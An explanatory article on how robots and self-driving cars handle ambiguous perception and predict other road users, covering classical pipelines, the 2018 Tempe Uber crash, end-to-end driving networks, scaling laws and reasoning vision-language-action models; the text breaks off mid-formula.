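# Large models and two hard problems in robotics: ambiguous perception and predicting what others will do

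## What makes perception ambiguous and other agents hard to predict

A robot that moves among people has to work out, many times a second, what is around it and what the people and vehicles nearby will do next. The evidence for both is usually incomplete. A dark shape at the kerb in a camera image may be a crouching child or a rubbish bag, and a car waiting at a junction without its indicator on may go either way. The first problem is perception ambiguity, in which the sensor data fit two or more readings of a scene that call for different actions. Uncertainty about whether a van is grey or silver doesn't matter if the robot would act the same way in both cases. The second problem is behaviour prediction, which means estimating the probable future movements or intentions of other agents. In robotics, agents include pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and anything else that moves by its own choice.

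Both problems are hardest for driverless cars, which meet strangers at speed, but a delivery robot on a pavement or a robotic trolley in a hospital corridor faces them too. Engineers long handled them with a chain of separate programs, each doing one job. Large general-purpose models might help where that chain fails.

### The classical pipeline

The chain has four stages: sensing, tracking, predicting and planning. A test car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group ran in Arizona in 2018 is a well-documented example, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined its design in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional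 set of points. Software combined the three kinds of data into a list of objects and labeled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A tracker linked the detections over time to give each object a history, a heading and a speed. The prediction stage used the label and history to generate several possible trajectories, or sequences of future positions. The planner compared those with the car's own intended path along a premapped route and changed speed or steering where they crossed.

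Engineers can inspect and test each stage of such a system separately, but each stage passes on a summary and discards the rest. If the detector outputs only the label "bag", later stages cannot recover any probability it assigned to the object being a child.

The labels are another weak point. A classical detector is a network trained on images in which people have marked a fixed list of categories. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one across that list, so even an object that belongs to none of the categories is assigned to one of them. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), a review of how brains, robots and road users cope with doubt, adds that such networks tend to be overconfident when engineers read their softmax outputs as probabilities. Streets are full of things that are on no list, such as a man in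 a dinosaur costume or a sofa on a bicycle trailer. Engineers call this the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

### Ambiguity in the signal and ambiguity in meaning

Some ambiguity arises because the sensor data is incomplete or corrupted, and more data helps resolve it. Low sun may wash out the camera image, a parked van may hide all of a pedestrian except her feet, or a shop window may show the reflection of a cyclist who is behind the car. Lidar supplies its own light, a second camera can capture what the van hides, and waiting half a second may bring the rest of the pedestrian into view.

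Other ambiguity is in what a scene means, and a better sensor cannot resolve it. A stop sign printed on a billboard can be sharp in the image, with the right shape, colour and lettering. Recognising it as a picture requires knowing that advertisements contain pictures of things. A detector with a category for stop signs but none for pictures of stop signs can classify the billboard correctly only by luck. Gestures can be ambiguous in the same way. A police officer's wave may mean "come on" or "stay there", or it may be for the car behind.

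Some researchers on human-robot interaction use the word "ambiguity" more narrowly. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) traces it mainly to instructions. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous if the table holds several apples, while a toy car out of the robot's view is a case of uncertainty. The paper also uses a standard division that helps with both problems discussed here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge is gained, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world itself. If a driver has not yet decided where to turn, the uncertainty is of the second kind, and no sensor can detect her choice before she makes it.

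What should a robot do when it cannot tell? Return to the shape at the kerb. Suppose that, of all the objects of that size in that kind of place, 2 in 100 are children and 98 are bags. These are the prior probabilities. Suppose also that a child would produce an image like this one with probability 0.6, and a bag with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(child | image) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 0.11

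The image has raised the chance of a child from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. A bag is still eight times as likely, so a detector that outputs only the most likely label will output "bag". Braking is still right, because it has the lower expected harm whenever hitting a child is more than about eight times as bad as stopping for nothing, and hitting a child is far worse than that. Cooke and colleagues find the same two steps, inference and then a choice weighted by risk, in neuroscience, robotics and behavioural science.

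The result depends heavily on the prior. If only one object in ten thousand were a child, the same image would put the chance of a child at 0.06 per cent, and a car that braked at such odds would brake constantly. Knowledge of the setting, such as a school street at three o'clock or a motorway at night, therefore matters as much as the image. Memory matters too, because each further image of the same kind multiplies the odds by six. A second image raises the chance of a child to 42 per cent, and a third raises it to 82 per cent. Real frames a tenth of a second apart share the same glare, so they add less, but a system that discards earlier images starts again from 2 per cent every time.

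### Prediction as a spread of possible futures

With other agents, the aim is a probability distribution over futures. If T is the future trajectory of one pedestrian, H₁ to Hₙ are the past movements of everyone in view, and S is the scene (kerbs, crossings, traffic lights), then a forecaster estimates

P(T | H₁, …, Hₙ, S)

The formula follows *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) but adds the scene. For cars, the scene provides much of the evidence. *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* (Kapania, 2025), an engineer's account from the driverless-car company Motional, lists road geometry, turn signals, traffic lights and signs among the inputs.

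That distribution includes two kinds of uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues illustrate them with a driverless car that approaches a junction at the same time as two human drivers. One driver may turn left or go straight on; the other may give way or turn left. These separate choices are called modes. Each mode also has a spread, since a driver who turns left may do it faster or slower, wider or tighter. Because the modes multiply across agents, two drivers with two options each make four joint futures, and ten pedestrians with two options each make 1,024, so a planner cannot simply work through every case at a busy crossing.

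A forecaster that gives only one answer does badly when there are two distinct likely outcomes. For example, a car approaching a T-junction may be equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right in a few seconds. Networks are often trained to minimise squared error, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the outcomes, which here is straight ahead, into the wall. That guess is always 10 metres off, so its expected squared error is 100. Guessing "left" is exactly right half the time and 20 metres off the other half, so its expected squared error is 200. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting that the car will go straight ahead, even though it will turn left or right.

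The usual yardsticks are little better at spotting the mistake. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all the time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/n) × Σ ‖predicted position − true position‖, summed over steps 1 to n

At the T-junction, "left", "right" and "into the wall" all have an expected final error of 10 metres. Researchers therefore often use a best-of-K score, where the forecaster submits K trajectories, commonly 20, and only the one closest to the truth counts. A forecaster that submits "left" and "right" correctly gets an error of zero. But the score does not depend on the probability the forecaster assigned to each path, and it rewards scattered guesses. A planner needs those probabilities because it cannot avoid all 20 predicted paths at once.

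Kapania reports that better average scores on the large public datasets do not always lead to better behaviour on the road, and that the self-driving company Motional now also measures how early a model detects a particular event, such as another car cutting in.

### From constant velocity to learned forecasters

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian's movement is to assume they will repeat their last step. Most tracking systems use this constant-velocity assumption in a Kalman filter, a method from control engineering that keeps a running estimate of position and velocity and of how uncertain they are. The filter alternates between two steps. In the first, it moves the estimate forward at the current velocity and widens the error band, since the person may have sped up or turned. In the second, it takes a new measurement and moves the estimate towards it by a fraction P / (P + R) of the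 gap, where P is the variance of the estimate and R that of the measurement. A noisy sensor therefore shifts the estimate only slightly. To predict further ahead, an engineer repeats the first step without the second, and the error band keeps growing. If the velocity is uncertain by half a metre per second, the position five seconds ahead is uncertain by two and a half metres, which is more than the width of many pavements.

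Constant velocity treats each person as if nobody else were there. In the mid-1990s two physicists at Stuttgart, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed a way to put the others in. They wrote a pedestrian's change of velocity as a sum of forces, which stand for motives and not for physical pushes:

change in preferred velocity = pull towards the goal + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random fluctuation

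The pull towards the goal is (1/τ) × (desired velocity − actual velocity), with a relaxation time τ of half a second, so a walker who has had to slow down soon speeds up again. The desired speed averages 1.34 metres per second. Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance. With the model's parameter values, a person standing a metre away produces an acceleration of about 0.25 metres per second squared, and one standing half a metre away produces about five times as much. People and obstacles behind the walker have half the effect. The model includes the fluctuation term partly to handle ambiguous cases, such as an obstacle that the walker can pass equally well on the left or the right.

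Simulated crowds following these few rules sorted themselves into lanes of people walking in the same direction, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns passing through, as real crowds do. But the model was made to describe crowds, and a robot would have trouble using it to forecast one stranger's movement, because the first term requires knowing where the stranger is going.

Learned forecasters replace the hand-written rules with a network fitted to recorded trajectories. In the 2010s these were mostly recurrent networks, which process a track one position at a time, often with an extra module that pooled information about the neighbours. Each new design had lower reported errors than the last. Schöller and colleagues then compared them with constant velocity on two standard datasets, with 1,950 pedestrians in five outdoor scenes. Each forecaster was given 3.2 seconds of movement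 and had to predict the next 4.8. The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth. Constant velocity had an average displacement error of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 for the two leading networks that gave a single prediction.

Their best-of-20 result is more telling still. They gave constant velocity twenty tries by adding random noise to the walking direction, and its error fell to 0.28 metres, ahead of the 0.32 of Social GAN, a network built to generate varied paths. Nothing had been learned; the guesses were merely fanned out. (Social GAN did win on three of the five scenes, so the verdict rests on the other two.)

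The networks did badly partly because they had memorised places. In four of the scenes most people crossed the picture horizontally, and in the fifth, called Hotel, most crossed it vertically. A plain network trained on the first four had an error of 1.59 metres on Hotel. When the researchers fed it relative movements and rotated the training tracks at random, the error dropped to 0.30 metres. They also found that cutting the history down to a single step made no difference. Giving a network the neighbours' past positions made it slightly worse, and even giving it their true future positions did not help.

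People are not simple to predict, even though most of them walk in a straight line most of the time. An average over all pedestrians mostly measures straight walking. The worst error that Schöller and colleagues show is for a pedestrian who suddenly turns sharply, and predicting her path matters far more to a robot than predicting the others. Assuming constant velocity also works less well over longer stretches. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) tested whether a forecast included the place where a walker ended up. A model that had learned the typical routes through a scene succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and constant velocity 39 per cent. The comparison somewhat favoured the learned model, which could predict several places while constant velocity could predict only one, but the gap is large.

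The 2019 result is now dated. It covered small networks, predictions a few seconds ahead and fewer than two thousand pedestrians, whereas Kapania describes current forecasters for cars that train on hundreds of millions of driving samples. Constant velocity is still assumed when computing time is short and predictions don't reach far ahead. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (August 2026) presents a planner for robots in crowds that still uses it for anyone walking in a straight line.

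### The freezing robot

A robot with a good forecast can still get stuck. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or takes a needless detour. People walk through the same crowd without trouble, so a path does exist.

A robot can freeze in a dense crowd because its forecasts are too uncertain. The error bands of a Kalman filter grow with time, and five seconds ahead, the zones where each person might be can overlap and leave no clear path. Many researchers therefore tried to sharpen the forecasts, but Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that this cannot be enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, a row of people coming towards it shoulder to shoulder would leave it no way forward without a collision.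 In reality the row would open to let the robot by, as it would for a person, but a planner that treats the others' paths as fixed cannot represent that. It needs a model of cooperation, in which the robot's movement and theirs depend on one another. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists the same two causes of freezing, overcautious forecasts and the missing model of cooperation.

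Trautman built a cooperation model and tested it on a robot in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. At densities close to one person per square metre, the robot did about as well as one under a human's remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

I think this is compatible with the finding that neighbours hardly matter for prediction, although the two seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things and a half-step aside barely changes an average displacement error.

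 In a packed room, that half-step is the gap the robot goes through.

Caution can be a drawback on roads too. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a car on its way to the airport that passes exit after exit because it plans for the worst case and never finds enough room to change lanes. A car that considers only the average outcome gets the passenger there on time but occasionally hits something.

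### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car described above struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds earlier, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 44 miles per hour, and with the hardest braking the software allowed, the car needed roughly 28 metres to stop. What happened in between is in the log that NTSB reconstructed:

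| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
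| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The same; alarm sounds |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A rule in the tracker made the changing labels more harmful. Whenever an object's label changed, the prediction stage ignored its earlier positions, so the software treated her as a new object after each change. An object labelled "other" had no assumed goal, so the software treated it as static. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so whenever one of those labels held for a moment, it predicted that she would move up the road, parallel to the car, when she was in fact walking across the road the whole time. If the software had kept her earlier positions and assumed constant velocity, it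 would very probably have predicted seconds earlier that she would enter the car's path.

The right label might not have been enough either. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their observed speed, and only if the label stayed the same. The design did not account for jaywalking even though the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and the fleet had driven that route some 50,000 times.

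The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the planner then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the impact speed. A rough calculation suggests that braking at the permitted maximum as soon as the emergency was detected, with no lag in the brakes, would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to below 20.

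The NTSB named the safety driver, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

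Afterwards Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake at once in an emergency. In the company's own simulation, the revised software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. These repairs are sensible, but each deals with a situation someone had already seen, not with the unseen situations that make up the long tail.

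### Vision-language models, vision-language-action models and end-to-end models

The newer approaches start from foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Foundation models in robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the earlier practice of training each robot model on a small dataset for a single job. Most foundation models are transformers, which split their input into small units called tokens and compute how strongly each token bears on every other. Words and patches of an image can both be tokens.

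A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is trained largely on pictures and writing from the internet, so it has no fixed list of categories. An engineer can ask it whether a stop sign is real or part of an advertisement, but how often it answers correctly has to be tested separately. VLMs might help with the long tail of rare situations because their training material includes billboards, police officers and people pushing bicycles.

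A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot movements or driving trajectories as well. This extension is modest because, as Firoozi and colleagues explain, developers can turn a series of robot actions into tokens just as they do with a sentence. Some VLAs also produce a reasoning trace before acting, which is text describing what the model sees, what it will do and why.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data directly to a planned movement. It may or may not use language. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images into a trajectory is end-to-end, and so is a network that has never processed a word. An end-to-end model doesn't have to label objects before planning, so it need not reduce a woman with a bicycle to one of four categories. However, engineers lose the list of objects and forecasts that let investigators reconstruct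 the Tempe crash line by line.

Industry is also starting to combine prediction and planning. According to Kapania, forecasts of other road users used to feed a separate planner made of hand-written rules, but developers now increasingly extend the forecasting networks to propose trajectories for the car itself. He also reports that Motional's larger models were better at junctions but more likely to make unrealistic forecasts, such as predicting that a car was about to parallel park when it was only slowing down for a stop sign.

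## The case for one network trained end to end on large amounts of data

Tesla, Wayve (a London firm) and Waabi (a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries and taxis) have gone further than merging prediction with planning, and each trains an end-to-end model. They disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, Waabi adds lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Wayve trains on cars with and without the extra sensors. But all three think one network can drive better than a chain of separate programs.

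### What the boundaries cost

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued for a single network trained end to end in a conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Separating perception, prediction and planning lets developers debug one stage at a time, but information is lost between stages, such as when a detector outputs only "bag" for a shape that may be a child.

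The obvious fix is to pass on probabilities instead of labels. Elluswamy accepts that engineers can do this but doubts that it works well in practice. One reason to agree is that an interface carries only the information its designers thought to include. It may give an 11 per cent probability that an object is a child but have no field for a head turned towards the road, or for a ball rolling out from behind a van.

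He also complains that nobody can write down what good driving is. In one of his clips, a huge puddle covers the car's lane. A rule would forbid entering the oncoming lane, but that lane is empty and the view ahead is clear, so the car uses it to go around the puddle. He thinks driving is full of small judgements like this, and that engineers can't code them one by one.

Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, makes the same argument in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from 2025. He also opposes the compromise of adding hard rules to a learned system, which he thinks often combines the faults of both. He most values generalisation, the ability to cope with things that were not in the training data. Wayve let journalists ride in its Nissan in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Elluswamy says Tesla's software had no Chinese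 training data when it first shipped to China, and Waabi runs lorries and taxis on the same model. These are the companies' own accounts of their successes, and Elluswamy told his audience that he had mostly shown them cases that went well.

### Imitation, drift and correction

Training starts with imitation of recorded human driving. In a simple example, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a network that receives a camera image, the car's current speed and acceleration, and the next manoeuvre on the route. It outputs 15 positions covering the next three seconds. Training compares these with where the human driver went and adjusts every weight in the network, including those in the layers that process the image, to shrink the gap. The network learns to represent whatever in the image helps it predict the path,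 so nobody has to specify what a pedestrian is.

Two of their choices show how easily this goes wrong. They gave the network the intended manoeuvre as an input because it outputs only one path and might otherwise average left and right at a T-junction. They also withheld the car's past positions, which predict the next few seconds so well that a network can score highly while nearly ignoring the road. Elluswamy describes the same danger on a larger scale. Thirty seconds of video from all of a car's cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, while the output is only two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. With that much input, a network can easily mistake a coincidence for a cause and learn, for example, to brake when branches move.

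Imitation also has a flaw that choosing inputs more carefully doesn't fix. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre towards the kerb. A small steering error therefore puts the car in a position that the training data barely covers. The network's next output is likely to be worse, which takes the car further from the positions in the recordings. Engineers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between training data and driving conditions.

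Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and errs once in a thousand. If errors didn't affect later decisions, a 30-second drive would contain 0.3 bad decisions on average. If the network never recovers, so that every decision after the first error is also bad, the average is about 41, or four seconds of bad driving. In a one-minute drive, the average is 0.6 if errors don't affect later decisions and about 149 if the network never recovers. Real networks do recover from many errors, so the higher figures are the worst case.

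The problem shows up in closed-loop testing, which lets the plan change what happens next, but not in open-loop testing, which only scores a plan against a recording. Naumann and colleagues had their networks drive in a simulator on motorways with little traffic. Once the training data passed 256 hours, the distance between departures from the road levelled off at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. They attribute this partly to covariate shift.

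One remedy is to let the network drive, collect the bad positions it gets into, add examples of how to steer back from them, and retrain. Another is reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulation. Starting from a scene, the network chooses a movement, and the simulator generates what the sensors would register next, including the reactions of other road users. These steps repeat until the drive ends. A reward function scores the result, for instance by adding points for progress and subtracting them for collisions, and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely. The network therefore practices handling the situations its own errors create, which recordings of human driving don't contain.

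Tesla's simulator is also a network, trained on the same recordings as the driving network but with the inputs and outputs swapped. It generates the next camera views from the current ones and an action. Elluswamy showed a clip in which an older version of the software passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, until the person in the car intervened. Engineers replayed the scene in the simulator, and the newer version gave the walker more room. Waabi trains and tests its driver in a similar simulator, Waabi World.

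An academic comparison suggests that practice in simulation helps a lot. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one driving network by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, using scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The network trained by reinforcement learning collided and left the road far less often, and covered 99 per cent of the distance to its goals. However, the test took place in simulation, where that network had also practised.

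### Prediction without a forecast

A network trained end to end doesn't have to output where others will go, because its forecast is implicit in the path it chooses. If the car slows as a cyclist nears a parked van, it is behaving as though she will pull out. The network only has to distinguish between futures that call for different plans, so it doesn't have to list all 1,024 joint futures of ten pedestrians who might each do one of two things.

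A network trained end to end may also learn the cooperation that Trautman had to model explicitly, because the recordings show drivers edging forward and others letting them in. Kendall says that Wayve's cars creep forward at blind turnings until the view is clear, and he credits this to training on simulated futures.

In Elluswamy's best example, a car ahead skidded on a slippery road, away from the Tesla's path and towards a barrier. A forecast that assumed constant velocity would have shown no conflict, but the Tesla was already slowing down before the other car hit the barrier.

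Jeon and colleagues tested whether networks represent the future of other vehicles or have merely learned that odd movements go with braking, which a clip can't establish. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate other vehicles' future positions from a network's internal values. The probes did better on those values than on the raw input, so the networks were implicitly predicting something about the future, mostly for vehicles doing simple things such as driving straight. The car's own plan often depended on these predictions. When the researchers edited the values to shift another vehicle's predicted position, the plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network and in 37 of 58 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

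Tesla restores part of the missing list of objects and forecasts by having the network produce auxiliary outputs alongside the movement: vehicles, traffic lights, road edges, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and explanations in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the gap. Waabi makes the stronger claim that its system is "fully interpretable", but a network could reconstruct the other car perfectly and still base its steering on something else. Kendall, by contrast, thinks it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single cause.

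### Scaling laws

If one network can learn all this from examples, how fast it improves with more of them matters a great deal. In language models, error falls along a power law as developers add data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and computation. Waymo has run the most thorough test of whether driving behaves the same way, although it rejects pure end-to-end systems as prone to "black box failures" (Waymo, 2026).

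At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 transformers with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network received five seconds of history and predicted the next eleven for eight road users at once, including the Waymo car. They fitted the lowest error reached with an amount of computation C by

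L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that the error approaches but never goes below. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. The best networks were also some 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation. That helps a robot, which has to run its network on board.

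Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the networks to plan for the car alone and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell roughly as a power law. This is the best evidence that scale improves driving and not just scores against recordings, but the measure counts a slow start as a failure just as it does a crash. They also warn that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a law for driving performance. Waymo's own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less careful, and suggests that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more data and larger models will perform better.

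The Waymo study is stronger evidence for scale than for removing boundaries. Its networks received positions, road lines and traffic-light states from a separate perception system instead of processing images, so the study kept one of the boundaries that Tesla objects to. However, Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this narrow input partly causes the floor, as one would expect if Elluswamy's argument is right.

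For a network that does start from images, Naumann and colleagues published a fit that lets anyone work out the price of improvement. With h hours of training data, and the error at 16 hours set to 1, the error in the final predicted position is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396)

Halving the amount above the floor of 0.543 takes 2^(1/0.396), or about 5.8, times as much data. A second halving brings the total to about 33 times the original amount of data, and a third to about 190 times. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. If it were −0.1, a single halving would take 1,024 times as much data.

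With the floor included, the formula gives an error of 0.581 at 8,192 hours, the most data used. Only 0.038 of that error lies above the floor. Halving that 0.038 would take about 47,000 hours and lower the total error by 3 per cent, and no amount of data would halve the total. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 5 per cent improvement would need another 273,000 hours.

That floor applies to the network they used, not to driving in general. With a larger image-processing part, the network matched the old error using about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. Scaling data alone is an inefficient way to reduce error, and the companies don't propose it.

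It is less clear whether the gains carry over to closed-loop driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that performance closely followed a power law in open-loop tests but did not improve indefinitely in closed loop, as Naumann and colleagues also found. Waymo's networks did keep improving, perhaps because they were trained on over fifty times as much data as NVIDIA's, or because their input was clean lists of objects rather than simulated images.

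### Average error and rare events

The main objection to this approach is that even a reliable scaling law describes average error, which can fall without any reduction in errors in rare situations. For example, if one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the position error is 10 metres in that situation and 0.9 metres in each of the others, the dangerous situation contributes only 1 millimetre to the average. If more data cuts the ordinary error by 1 per cent but doubles the error in the dangerous situation, the average still falls by 8 millimetres.

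Jeon and colleagues found signs of this. With more data, their imitation network got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it still didn't distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Before a collision, the vehicle it was about to hit stood out in the network's internal values only in the last second. When the researchers removed all other traffic, which should make driving easier, the network left the road more often, apparently because it had come to rely on other cars to locate the road. These were small networks trained on at most about 200 hours of driving, so the result shows how scaling can be misleading but doesn't establish what happens at Tesla's scale.

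Elluswamy replies that a large fleet encounters rare events often enough to learn from them. Tesla's self-driving software is in 1.3 million vehicles, and he says it has been used for over 10 billion miles of driving. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred about a hundred times in that distance, whereas the chance of even one example in the 5.6 million miles of Waymo's scaling study is about 1 in 18. Tesla's engineers search the fleet's data for such cases, add them to the training set and test new versions against them. Adding selected cases is a better answer than volume alone because it changes the mix of the data. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

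Companies generate their own examples of events too rare for even a fleet to record. Tesla can take a recording of an ordinary motorway and make the car on the right cut in. Kendall says that simulated worlds recombine real data rather than replace it, and he thinks that a perfect simulator would amount to solving self-driving. So part of the difficulty moves into the simulator, which has few examples of how people behave in events that are rarely recorded. In 2025 Waabi put the realism of its simulator at 99.7 per cent. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company compares a simulated lorry with lorries on real roads and thinks the match is now close enough to prove safety without driving the equivalent miles. But the 99.7 per cent is an average, so a simulator could reach it and still get the rare cases wrong.

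Generated data helps to some extent. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary single-camera videos into multi-camera training scenes. Driving networks trained on these scenes handled rare events better in closed-loop tests. The gain depended less on the amount of data than on how closely it resembled those events, so developers need some idea of which events the data should resemble. But when interviewers asked Kendall which corner cases his cars still handle badly, he said there were loads, and that they were too rare to sort into types.

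## The case for models that reason in words before they act

If the remaining failures are too rare to sort into types, developers can't collect examples of each type. Motional, NVIDIA and a research team at Waymo argue that a car could still handle an event missing from its driving data by combining general knowledge about the things involved, as people do. A driver who has never seen a mattress slide off a van still knows roughly how heavy a mattress is, and that the van's driver may stop to fetch it. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026), Motional's vice president of autonomy technology, says he wants a driving model to "think through a situation it has never encountered before".

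One argument for this view is that a model that understood the parts of a scene and could combine them would not need a recording of every scene. Suppose an awkward scene combines one of 50 obstacles, one of 50 things a person might be doing next to it, and one of 50 road layouts. Those 150 parts make 125,000 scenes, most of which even a large fleet would rarely record.

A vision-language model (VLM) gets its general knowledge from the pictures and text it trains on before it processes any driving data. Reasoning in words is a further step, which NVIDIA presents as a way to solve complex problems one stage at a time. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has generated "the lane ahead is closed", everything it computes afterwards, including the path, can depend on that text. Engineers can also read the text when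 something goes wrong. However, a model might benefit from general knowledge without writing out its reasoning while it drives, so the claim that general knowledge helps is separate from the claim that reasoning in words helps.

### Driving tasks written as text

Waymo's EMMA, which Hwang, Xu and colleagues described in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the idea in its simplest form. They started from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and wrote nearly everything except the camera images as text. The prompt included the route instruction and the car's recent positions written as numbers, and the model output a list of future positions in the same format. Given a different prompt, the same model listed nearby objects with their three-dimensional positions or traced the lanes. Because Gemini already produced text, EMMA could use what Gemini had already learned. Training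 EMMA on planning, object detection and road layout together improved all three.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few image frames, so it had little memory of a scene. It also did not use lidar or radar, and it needed a lot of computation to run.

### From pixels to a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 keeps the general-purpose model but no longer writes the path as text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that text coordinates are slow to generate and may describe a path no car could follow.

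A hypothetical example shows how the parts of their system work together. Cones close the car's lane 40 metres ahead, and a worker beside them is waving one arm.

The car films this with two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. In the standard version, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels. At that distance the worker is roughly 40 pixels tall in the telephoto image and his hand is only a few pixels across, so one or two tokens hold most of the evidence about him. Wang and colleagues found that a compressor could cut the count to 8 tokens per image without raising the average planning error, but that average would hardly change if the compressor lost the detail of one man's hand.

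The tokens go to the backbone, a VLM called Cosmos-Reason, along with the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction. NVIDIA had trained this model on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to give it some physical common sense. From these inputs, the model generates a reasoning trace of about 40 tokens. In the invented scene, the trace might be "Nudge left across the lane line, because cones close the lane and a worker is waving traffic through." The closest real example in the paper has cones and barriers but no worker, and the trace correctly has the car nudging right to avoid them.

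A second, smaller network then produces the path. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns) for each tenth of a second, 64 pairs in all. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions, which keeps the path close to what a car can physically do. The network generates the numbers by flow matching, which means starting from random noise and moving step by step towards a plausible plan. In training, it is given a mixture of a real action a and noise ε,

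a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

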